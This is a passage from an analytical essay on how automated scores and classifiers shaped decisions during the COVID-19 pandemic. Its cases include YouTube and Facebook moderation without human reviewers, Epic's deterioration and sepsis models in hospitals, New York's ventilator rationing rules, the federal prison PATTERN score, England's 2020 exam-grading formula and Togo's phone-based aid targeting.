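Facebook also lost much of its ability to find its own mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals, so a low number of reversals in that quarter is a poor measure of accuracy. It stopped estimating how common violent content and adult nudity were on the platform because it prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. Crises leave such poor records in large part because a company short of reviewers also lacks the people who would normally count its errors.

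Outside groups reported both wrongful removals and failures to remove hate speech. Scott and Kayali report that scores of Syrian activists who used social media to document possible war crimes lost their accounts overnight, often with no right of appeal. French anti-racism campaigners counted over 40% more hate speech on Twitter and said that the platform had removed less than 12% of those posts. These reports come from campaigners and include no comparison that would isolate the effect of the missing staff, but they are consistent with the idea that a classifier without reviewers can remove too much of one kind of content and too little of another.

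### When the reviewers came back

Human reviewers returned gradually. By August 2020, Facebook had many reviewers working from home and a smaller number in offices. In September, Mohan said YouTube was bringing more people back, though Tubefilter could not give a date for a full return.

Instagram's figures recovered quickly. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reported that in the third quarter, action on suicide and self-injury content was back at 1.3 million items and action on child nudity and exploitation was back at 1.0 million. Because the figures fell when reviewers left and recovered when they returned, they are better evidence of the reviewers' effect than a simple before-and-after comparison. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Facebook was improving its software in the same months. Overall review capacity was also still below normal, so the recovery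 probably depended heavily on Facebook assigning its available reviewers to these subjects first.

Appeals took longer to recover. In November 2020, a Facebook user in India shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language news outlet, with text criticising the government and a Hindu nationalist organisation. Facebook removed the post, restricted the account and told the user that it could not review an appeal because of COVID-19. Facebook admitted its mistake after the Oversight Board, which hears challenges to the company's moderation decisions, took up the case. In its April 2021 decision, *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*, the board urged Facebook to restore human review and appeals to pre-pandemic levels.

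A human reviewer made the original mistake in that case. Facebook told the board that reviewers look at thousands of items a day and can't always watch videos in full. So the classifiers of 2020 should be compared with hurried people who also made mistakes. The account restriction, however, was automatic. The reviewer had no say in it and didn't know whether removing the post would trigger one. YouTube's decision to withhold strikes guarded against this kind of knock-on penalty.

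YouTube removed 9.6 million videos in the first quarter of 2021, according to its *Managing content responsibly*. That is well above early 2020 but not far above the usual level of about 8 million, so it doesn't show whether the emergency practice persisted. Reinstatements fell from about 161,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 26,483 in the third quarter of 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

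European law now requires large platforms to publish some of the information that was missing in 2020. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that YouTube received 741,820 notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025 and processed 221,631 of them, or 30%, with no human involvement. The notices are legal complaints, mostly about copyright, so the percentage can't be compared with the removals of 2020. But the report directly counts the cases that no person handled, and YouTube's account of its record quarter included no such count.

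### Who made the decision

YouTube's managers decided to let its classifiers remove some videos without human review, a change the company announced in March. They also decided where to accept more errors and which penalties to withhold. The staff shortage meant that many flagged videos would go unreviewed, but it didn't force YouTube to take them down. The time-pressure experiments study a different kind of change, in which tired reviewers stop checking.

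Training against automation bias could have prevented wrongful removals only where a person saw the system's output. In the worked example, even if the remaining reviewers had checked their 50,000 videos perfectly, a rule set by somebody else would still have determined whether the other 150,000 stayed up.

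## Hospital prediction scores during the COVID-19 pandemic

While YouTube and Facebook were sending their reviewers home, hospitals were recruiting extra clinicians. Dozens of hospitals also started using software scores to identify the COVID-19 patients most likely to get worse. Staff still made the final decisions, and there is surprisingly little evidence that they deferred to the scores, given that the disease was new and many clinicians were working outside their specialty. In one of the two best-documented cases, a hospital switched off its alerts. In the other, a trial elsewhere, few of the doctors surveyed had added the score to their patient lists.

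### How a deterioration score works

A deterioration score estimates how likely a hospital patient is to become much sicker in the next day or so. The most widely available one in the US is the Epic Deterioration Index, part of Epic Systems' patient-record software. It uses data that staff already record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, nurses' assessments and blood tests. Every 15 minutes it produces a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater risk that, within about 12 to 38 hours, the patient will die or need resuscitation, intensive care or a rapid-response team (specialists who come to the ward when someone suddenly worsens).

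*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes Epic's deterioration index as a logistic regression with 31 inputs. In such a model, each input raises or lowers a total by a fixed weight, and a formula converts the total into a risk. Epic keeps the weights secret. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company built the index on data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. Singh, Valley and colleagues also found that a patient's score can fluctuate from one 15-minute interval to the next, partly because the index uses only the latest value of each measurement and ignores earlier normal ones.

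The index has no effect until a hospital decides who sees its scores and what should happen at which score. One hospital might display the score in a column that few people look at, while another might send an alert to a nurse's phone. Singh and colleagues note that health systems used the index in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds during the pandemic.

### New uses for an old score

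In April 2020, Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) promoted the index for use with COVID-19 and quoted a doctor who said it was "helping save lives". A month later, Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients. According to a news summary in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), hospitals would normally have tried such a tool on hundreds of patients and adjusted their routines before relying on it, but many were still trying to validate the index while they used it.

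Epic's May announcement describes clinicians using the score to help decide which patients to watch closely and which to transfer to a hospital with free intensive-care beds. The transfer decisions go further than warning a ward team because they affect who gets a scarce bed.

Parkview Health, one of the hospital systems in the announcement, found that 75% of patients with a mid-range score eventually went to intensive care. If staff used the score to choose whom to move, some patients may have gone there because of their score, and the 75% would partly measure how often staff followed the score rather than how accurate it was. Parkview also found that in more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the score had shown high risk over three hours earlier. In the other cases, which could be more than half, it gave less warning or none.

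Vishal Khetpal and Nishant Shah, physicians whose hospitals used the index, described it in the Undark article *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril*. The score appeared prominently on every admitted patient's chart. They worried that it might eventually replace doctors' own triage (sorting patients by urgency) and that trainees would learn to look for whatever counted toward the index. They didn't describe a case in which either had happened.

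### The Michigan test

*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter) reports that in March 2020 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track for patients who were stable but still needed care. Two weeks before the planned opening, it settled on Epic's index to flag patients at risk. A low score might help identify patients who could be sent to the field hospital.

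Michigan was well placed to test the idea because its computers had been calculating the index in the background since late 2018. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't influence the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Singh and colleagues examined 392 COVID-19 admissions to ordinary wards between 9 March and 20 May. Of these patients, 103 (26%) deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

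The index had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.79, meaning it had a 79% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers then chose two thresholds with the help of intensive-care doctors.

| | Reached 68.8 at any time | Stayed below 37.9 for the first 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
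| Patients tested | 392 | 286 still in hospital who had not yet deteriorated |
| Deteriorated, among all tested | 26% | 19% |
| Deteriorated, among those meeting the condition | 74% | 10% |
| Deteriorating patients on the correct side of the threshold | 39% | 91% |

About 55 patients reached the threshold score of 68.8, and roughly 40 of them deteriorated, with a median warning of 24 hours. More than 60 other patients deteriorated without ever reaching it. If a hospital had reserved its closest monitoring for patients above the threshold, it would have missed most of those who needed it.

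The low threshold mattered more for the field hospital. Out of 100 patients below it, about 10 would later deteriorate, compared with 19 out of 100 chosen at random from the same group. That cuts the risk nearly in half, but one in ten is still a lot for a building with few facilities. Karandeep Singh, who led the study and chaired Michigan's committee on clinical software, told Reuters that the team didn't think this was enough to base a decision on. Singh and colleagues also advised against reducing anyone's care based on the score alone. They didn't test whether doctors using their own judgement would have done better, which a full hospital would need to know.

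Michigan considered using the score to allocate places if patients far exceeded its capacity, but that never happened and the score was not used this way. The episode shows how a crisis can give managers a reason to use a tool they consider inadequate. Reuter adds that Michigan's rapid-response teams used the index to decide which patients to check on. She gives no date, but this was probably after the study, because clinicians couldn't see the score while it was under way.

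Staff at a field hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, used a simple score based on vital signs, age and type 2 diabetes to determine which patients should move to a hospital with an intensive-care unit, according to UMass Medical School. Half of the COVID-19 patients arriving at the health system's emergency departments were low-risk by this score, and only 1% of those deteriorated. Its developers described it as support for clinicians' decisions. The school's account documents the change in the score's purpose but not how often clinicians overruled it, so it is unclear whether they made the transfer decisions themselves or followed the score.

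### Which hospitals used prediction tools

Reuter contacted 80 hospitals for the trade publication MedCity News between January and April 2021. Of the 26 that replied, 12 (46%) had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response. The true share among all 80 could be from 15%, if none of the other 54 used such tools, to 83%, if they all did. Larger hospitals and academic centres used them more often.

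Several big institutions saw the crisis as a reason to avoid prediction models. UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health told Reuters that they had chosen not to use them. LAC+USC, a 600-bed public hospital in Los Angeles, went without them even during an alarming winter surge. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would still suit next month's.

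In the survey's clearest example of rationing by score, the Cleveland Clinic rationed phone calls. At first, anyone who tested positive could join a home-monitoring programme. When thousands did, the nurses couldn't contact them all, so the clinic used a model's estimate of each patient's risk of hospitalisation to prioritise whom they would call daily. For patients near the cut-off, a different score could easily have meant no daily call. A patient's race affected the estimate far more than any illness they had besides COVID-19. Reuter doesn't report whether nurses could add someone with a low score, so it is unclear how far the model determined who was called daily.

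Hospitals could choose from many prediction models built for COVID-19, but most were poor. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and updated the review as new ones appeared. An early version covered 145 models, including 50 that predicted severity. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* quotes the review's description of all 50 as "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic." Bias here means flaws in how researchers built or tested a model that distort its apparent accuracy. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* adds that every mortality model in the review's July 2020 update had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

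Singh and colleagues give a typical example, a model with an AUC of 0.95 whose developers used 75 inputs and data from only 133 patients. With so many inputs and so few patients, a model can fit the peculiarities of those patients and then do much worse on other patients.

By its fourth update, the review covered 784 candidate models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four of the 144 eligible models on patients in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the others could not be tested because they needed measurements that the hospitals' data lacked, and for 11 the developers had neither published the full model nor supplied it on request. Given how few models could be tested, choosing Epic's index was defensible. Singh told Reuter that Michigan "had to go with the score we had".

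### Sepsis alerts that a hospital switched off

Michigan used another Epic product to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused these alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether the nurses were right about the volume of alerts by comparing the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it.

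| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients triggering an alert each day | 9% | 21% | |

Some of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 people would have come to only 14%, so the rest of the increase must have come from new alerts. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts that the model's scores would produce with the same threshold at every hospital, so staff at a particular hospital may have seen more or fewer.

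Singh gave two possible reasons in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*: the remaining patients were sicker, and dataset shift may have affected the model, meaning that the cases or data reaching it were no longer like those it was built and tested on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains how such a shift could have happened. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful clue to bacterial sepsis. Once the wards were full of people with a viral disease that also causes fever, fever became a much weaker clue, although nobody had changed the software.

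Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious". Wong and colleagues are more careful and say that they didn't measure accuracy. Singh was an author of both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups. Even correct alerts could have become a burden when more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients were deteriorating.

Whatever the cause, staff switched the system off, which took more than individual nurses ignoring alerts. Nurses noticed that the alerts no longer matched what they saw and had someone to tell, and a committee had the authority to act. Nobody has reported how nurses responded to individual alerts before the pause, so the override rate for those weeks is unknown. The pause may also have put patients with bacterial sepsis at risk, because it removed the warnings for them too.

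When YouTube let its classifier remove videos without review, it saved its remaining staff work, but a sepsis alert gives a nurse more work because somebody has to assess the patient. A short-staffed organisation has a motive to accept outputs that save work and silence those that add it. If that is right, hospital staff were most likely to defer to scores that freed beds by labelling patients as low-risk.

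### A trial that hid the score from half the patients

NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested a prediction score in a randomised trial. Its model identified COVID-19 patients who were unlikely to have a serious complication in the next 96 hours and so might be ready to go home. *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how software at four hospitals randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. Clinicians saw a green, orange or red score, updated every 30 minutes, for patients in one group and a grey "NA" for those in the other.

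The main analysis covered 1,010 patients who had at least one green score and left hospital alive without needing intensive care. After the first green score, the median remaining stay was 3.18 days when clinicians could see the score and 3.23 days when they couldn't (p = 0.8). Deaths and returns to hospital didn't differ detectably either. The study compared showing an output with hiding it, as the bail trial in Dane County did. Its results give no sign that clinicians were using the score to decide who went home.

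But few doctors may have been paying attention to the score. In early 2021, the researchers checked 22 hospital physicians who had regularly treated COVID-19 patients and found that only five had added it to a patient list. Others could have seen it in a separate summary report, which staff opened about four times per patient per week. The system didn't record who had looked at which score, or what they did next.

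Low use also limits what the trial could detect. Major and colleagues designed it to find a half-day difference in length of stay. If a quarter of the doctors used the score and sent their green patients home a full day earlier, the average stay would fall by only a quarter of a day, which the trial could easily have missed. Each doctor also treated patients from both groups, so anything they learned from the visible scores could have affected how they treated patients whose scores were hidden.

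The researchers had built the model on data from the spring surge, when hospitals sent stable patients home with oxygen to free beds. Enrolment in the trial began on 15 May, as the pressure on beds was easing, and doctors came to prefer keeping such patients in hospital until they could manage without oxygen. Some nursing homes also refused anyone who still tested positive. A green score couldn't shorten those stays, even if a doctor trusted it. The trial is therefore better evidence about the months after the first wave than about its worst weeks.

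NYU moved many newly recruited clinicians and non-specialists onto its COVID-19 wards. Major and colleagues think this made it harder to tell people about the score, at a time when everyone was already receiving a large number of messages about the pandemic. The earlier suggestion that borrowed staff might rely on software more than regular staff do therefore applies only if they know the software exists. After the trial, the researchers planned to retire the model.

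### What later studies of Epic's index add

More recent comparisons suggest that doctors who ignored the index in 2020 may not have lost much. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues tested six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. They set the thresholds so that each score flagged about the same share of patients who were not deteriorating.

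| Score | Type | AUC | Median warning at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points tally | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points tally | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points tally | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The medians count patients who never reached the threshold as having zero hours' warning. NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, adds up points for six signs such as breathing rate and temperature, and a nurse can work it out on paper. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* notes that England's health service requires its successor, NEWS2, in ambulances and acute hospitals. The best machine-learning model clearly beat both scores, but the product that came with the hospitals' record software did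 worse than NEWS. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* also puts eCART ahead of NEWS (0.834 against 0.766).

At the high-risk threshold, only 14.5% of the Epic index's warnings at Yale were correct. The 74% in Michigan isn't comparable, because Singh and colleagues counted deterioration at any point in the stay and studied much sicker patients. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) tested the index at eight Midwestern hospitals in early 2021. At a threshold of 37.4, staff would have had to check 48 scores to find one patient who would deteriorate within 12 hours.

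The studies above all test accuracy. Gallo and colleagues came closer to testing a score's influence, in a study at Stanford Hospital covering January 2021 to November 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is practically identical to one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second triggers the alert. Comparing patients just below and just above the threshold is therefore almost like changing the system's output for the same patient.

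Among about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, the alert reduced emergency escalations (a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1, but it included zero when the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold. They found no significant change in deaths. Staff decide on calls and transfers, so part of the fall could reflect problems they handled at the bedside rather than healthier patients. Either way, the alert changed what happened to patients, though it required staff only to discuss the patient and didn't specify a treatment. The estimate averages surge weeks with ordinary ones, so it can't show whether staff gave alerts more weight when the wards were full.

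A larger study at 11 hospitals in New Jersey found a bigger benefit. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the index with automatic alerts. The study's design was weaker, because it compared results before and after the change and the hospitals trained their staff at the same time. Rapid-response activations rose from 25.3% of high-risk stays to 37.5%. If every high-risk stay produced an alert, five in eight still had no activation, which suggests that the software was not deciding for the teams.

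Stanford's hospital system sent its alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor, and saw an estimated decrease in rapid-response calls and cardiac arrests that was not statistically significant. RWJBarnabas alerted its rapid-response teams directly, and activations of those teams rose by half.

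## Scores made binding by emergency order

In the hospitals described above, staff could use their own judgment after seeing a score. During the same pandemic, some authorities made scores part of the rules for deciding who would get a ventilator, who could leave prison or which grade a student received. Automation bias matters much less in these cases, because staff may have to apply a score even when they can see that it is wrong.

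Most of these scores were points tallies or simple statistical formulas, and only one of the cases below, an aid programme in Togo, used machine learning. The others are still relevant because a points tally can settle an outcome just as a more complex model can. Published points systems are also easier to study, since a researcher can rerun the rule on old records, change one line and count how many results change. Software often calculates the scores. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital system in Rochester, New York, set out in March 2020 to turn the state's ventilator guideline into a working algorithm, updated every 30 minutes with data from inpatients' records.

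### New York's ventilator rules

Crisis standards of care are rules for rationing treatment when a health system can't give everyone the usual care. New York's rules for ventilators are the *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), which the State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote with an influenza pandemic in mind. Their stated aim is to save the most lives, and they consider only a patient's chance of surviving the immediate illness. The guidelines are voluntary and non-binding by their own terms, so a score would bind staff only where a hospital or the state put the rules into effect. Once in effect, the rules leave very little to the treating doctor's judgement.

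First, the doctor checks for conditions that lead to death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as certain cardiac arrests or burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less. Patients with these conditions get no ventilator while ventilators are scarce. The Task Force removed kidney dialysis from an earlier list of these conditions and refused to add "do not resuscitate" orders, because neither means that a patient is about to die.

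The next step is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which most ventilator-rationing protocols use. It gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure, so the total ranges from 0 (all six working normally) to 24 (the worst possible result). The total determines a colour, and staff repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator, then every 48 hours.

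| Colour | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (first in line) | 7 or less, or one failing organ | 7 or less and falling | 7 or less and falling steadily |
| Yellow (if any are left over) | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, down by under 3 points in 72 hours |
| Blue (none while scarce) | Above 11 | Above 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged | Above 11, or 7 or less and unchanged |

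An excluded condition also makes a patient blue at any stage. Green is for people who don't need a ventilator. Patients who started as yellow can become red at 48 hours if their score has fallen and is no higher than 11.

A triage officer or committee, not the treating doctor, chooses the colour, using data the doctor sends and without meeting the patient. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, call this "role sequestration" and expect it to make the system run smoothly. But it also means that whoever chooses the colour lacks the direct knowledge of the case that probably helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resist wrong scores.

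The officer may not compare two patients of the same colour. If there are more red patients than ventilators, a lottery decides who gets one. A lottery also decides which blue patients lose theirs. The Task Force argued that scores of 5 and 6 mean practically the same chance of survival, and that comparing patients would invite bias and force doctors to abandon their own patients.

At the first assessment, going from 11 to 12 moves a patient from yellow to blue, but going from 12 to 20 leaves the patient in blue. After 120 hours, a patient whose score has stayed at 5 and one whose score has stayed at 15 are both blue, and they are equally likely to lose their ventilators.

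### What the rules would have done in April 2020

Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, applied the rules to the records of a hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. They assumed that rationing would begin once 250 patients needed one, which happened on 31 March 2020. The simulated crisis lasted about 15 days and involved 674 patients. All of them had actually received ventilators, so the researchers knew who survived with one. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the lotteries could come out differently each time.

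In the simulation, an average of 164 patients, nearly a quarter of the total, lost or were refused a ventilator. In reality, 44.4% of these patients survived, compared with 34.8% of the patients who received a reallocated ventilator in the simulation. If everyone without a ventilator dies, as the simulation assumes, the rules would have caused about 73 deaths and prevented about 53. The difference in survival rates narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), and the data come from a single hospital system. Still, there is no sign here that the rules would have achieved their purpose of moving ventilators to people more likely to survive.

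Most of the harm came from the reassessments. About 154 of the 164 patients were already on a ventilator and would have lost it under the rules. Almost half had been on one for at least a week and had either a score of 8 to 11 or a low score that wasn't improving. About 61% of these patients actually survived, compared with 40% of new patients in the red group. The Task Force had based its periods of 48 and 120 hours on the expected course of severe influenza, though it said they might need to change with the disease. COVID-19 patients often needed a ventilator for longer than that (the median was 12 days).

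The guideline also didn't cover every case. For example, its chart assigns no colour to a patient who still scores 8 to 11 after 120 hours. Walsh and colleagues treated such patients as ineligible, so the result depends partly on how they interpreted the rules.

About half the daily scores also lacked at least one of the six components, often because sedated or paralysed patients couldn't have a full neurological examination. The researchers counted a missing component as 0, the score for a healthy organ, as other studies have done. Among patients who were red at the first assessment, 31% lacked three or more components, and only 20% of those with that many missing survived, about the same rate as blue patients. A patient who arrived too ill for the full set of tests could therefore be given top priority.

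Walsh and colleagues made a small change to the rules, splitting the blue group into three by current score and taking ventilators from the sickest first. The share of rationed patients who would have survived fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, although the number rationed rose to 188. They tested the change on the same patients whose records had exposed the problem, which tends to make a new rule look better than it is.

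The first assessment did slightly better in the Rochester study, in which Herington and colleagues simulated 3,707 hospital admissions with one ventilator for every two patients. New York's colour bands saved 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than a pure lottery, while ranking patients by exact SOFA score saved 17 more and ranking them by age saved 29 more. The bands did worse than every other rule except the lottery, perhaps because sorting patients into three groups discards much of the information in the score. The study didn't include reassessment, so it doesn't contradict the New York City result, because a SOFA score could be mildly useful for deciding who gets a ventilator and still be a bad reason for taking someone off one.

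The two studies describe ventilator rationing that hardly happened. Walsh and colleagues cite only one case in New York City that spring, and it followed the guideline. The city had prepared for many more. It issued guidance with the same three steps, and Dastidar reports in *Balancing COVID-19 Quantity and Quality of Care via Geographic Redistribution* that some hospitals appointed triage committees. Arizona activated crisis standards in June 2020, and Idaho extended them to the whole state in September 2021. Activation allows hospitals to ration, but they can also use it to put beds in corridors or give each nurse more patients, without comparing SOFA scores. The number of activations is therefore a poor measure of how often hospitals used scores to decide who got a ventilator.

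### A reoffending score as a filter for leaving prison

A score did affect thousands of decisions in US federal prisons. PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) was developed under the First Step Act, a 2018 prison reform law. It adds up points for factors such as age, history of violence and prison courses completed, then puts each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high category for risk of reoffending. The law was meant to let prisoners lower their scores by taking part in programmes.

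On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons to let more prisoners serve their sentences at home, away from the virus. The Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) lists PATTERN among several "discretionary factors" and denies "priority treatment" to prisoners with "anything above a minimum score". Officials were also to consider the "totality of circumstances" for each person, including age, health, conduct and crime.

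As written, the order made the score one factor to weigh, and a higher score only lowered a prisoner's priority. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* predicted two days later that a bad score would overrule the other factors, and that seems to be roughly what happened. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Brief Technical Evaluation Report* (2024) lists a minimum score among the things candidates were initially "required" to have, which made the score a condition in practice.

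A bad PATTERN score could keep someone in prison, but a good score alone could not get anyone released, because prisoners also needed a health risk, a clean recent record and somewhere to live. The score effectively decided the outcome for prisoners who met every other condition, but made no difference to those without a home to go to.

### Objections to the score, and a moving cut-off

A week later, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), signed by well over a hundred organisations, asked Barr to withdraw the order. The letter cited a Justice Department analysis in which 7% of Black men and 30% of White men fell into the minimum category. It attributed the gap to arrest and court records that reflect how police and judges have treated Black people, and noted that people of colour also faced a higher risk of dying from COVID-19.

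The letter's second objection would hold even if the score were perfectly fair between races. A prisoner's risk of reoffending does not indicate their risk of catching a deadly disease in a crowded prison, and whoever set the category boundaries had not weighed the two against each other. According to the letter, a prisoner with an 89% chance of going three years without a rearrest or a technical violation would not get priority. That cut-off might be sensible for deciding who needs a rehabilitation course, but it is much harder to defend for deciding who stays in prison during an outbreak.

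ProPublica obtained an unpublished draft in which the Bureau had made the minimum category far harder to reach. The draft required a man to have a violent-reoffending score of 6 or less, instead of the 21 or less in the rules published in 2019. Blayne Davis, who was in prison for fraud and had completed over 30 courses, scored 7. He waited while officials called out the names of people going home, and then learned from staff that he was now "low" instead of "minimum". The Bureau confirmed to ProPublica that it had changed the categories without telling the public.

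By 21 May 2020, about 3,050 people had moved to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under the Bureau's supervision. Roughly 20% would have been minimum-risk under the 2019 categories, but many of them would have failed other conditions, so the score can't fully explain the slow pace. Still, officials had shifted the boundary by 15 points without any change in Davis's behaviour. "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument," the law professor Brandon Garrett told ProPublica.

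That May, a federal judge ordered the prison at Elkton, Ohio, where an outbreak had killed prisoners, to consider people in the low category too. The government asked the Supreme Court to stop the order. In April 2021 the Bureau began to treat low and minimum scores equally. The Department of Justice's *Home Confinement* (2023) records this change and a stricter rule that excluded anyone with a current or past violent offence. A committee at headquarters also began to approve some people who narrowly missed the criteria, which restored a little of the judgement called for in the first order.

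### Did the people sent home reoffend?

*CARES Act Home Confinement* (2023), a report from Senator Cory Booker's office named after the emergency law that widened the scheme, found that only 22 of 13,204 people sent home (0.17%) had been rearrested for a new offence. The Niskanen Center's *Safer smarter and cheaper* (2023) also gives the rearrest rate for federal prisoners released in 2005, which was 33.7% within three years, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. People on home confinement are electronically monitored, many had been home for a much shorter time, and the criteria had selected them for being low-risk.

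The Federal Bureau of Prisons made a fairer comparison by matching people sent home under the emergency law with similar people who weren't. In the year after their sentences ended, 3.7% of the first group and 5.0% of the second were back in prison or had a new arrest. The difference disappeared when the Bureau limited the second group to people who had also spent time in home confinement.

While still serving their sentences at home, 4.2% of the emergency group failed in one of these ways, compared with 1.3% of their matches. The emergency group spent longer at home and so had more time to fail, which is a likelier explanation than the Bureau's, a small sample, given that there were 4,511 matched pairs. Once the analysis allowed for time, the emergency group's risk was about 27% higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

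None of these figures covers the people whom the score kept in prison, so they can't show whether the cut-off was in the right place. One would expect low reoffending from either an accurate filter or one that was much too strict. The best test would be to compare people just above and just below the cut-off, as researchers did with Stanford's deterioration alerts. The Bureau considered this but couldn't do it because it had stored only the final categories, not the scores. It adds that staff calculated the scores by hand in the early years and made mistakes. An arithmetic error could have kept someone like Davis, who was one point over the cut-off, in prison for months with the virus nearby.

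A score used to make decisions also has to be ready on time. *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Bureau of Prisons completed only about 75% of initial risk assessments within the required 28 days.

### Exam grades, vaccines and cash aid

England cancelled its school exams in 2020. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For large classes, its formula ignored the predicted grades. It estimated a spread of grades from the school's past results, adjusted this for the current students' earlier exam performance, and assigned the grades in rank order. A strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore miss a top grade the teacher had predicted. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions.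 After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula and gave students the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Teachers' grades raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, an increase that is hard to explain by better students. Ofqual had built the formula to prevent this kind of grade inflation.

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used a points formula to rank staff for their first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The formula was based on age and on infections in each person's job and department. Junior doctors scored low because they are young and, since they rotate between wards, had no fixed place of work in the data. Only seven of the more than 1,300 junior doctors made the first list, although many were treating COVID-19 patients every day. They protested, and the hospital's leaders apologised and changed the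 plan. The formula involved no machine learning, and any ward manager who read the list could probably have spotted the mistake.

In Togo, the government wanted to pay emergency cash to the rural poor but had no register of who they were. Researchers and the charity GiveDirectly helped by using satellite images to find the poorest districts and then a machine-learning model to estimate from phone records which residents were poorest. People applied by phone, and the estimate determined whether they were eligible. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and their co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. They also calculated that it would exclude 9% to 35% more than methods based on a full social register. Since Togo had no such register, the model was arguably the best option, even though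 nobody reviewed individual cases and it could do little for poor people without phones.

### Binding rules or discretion

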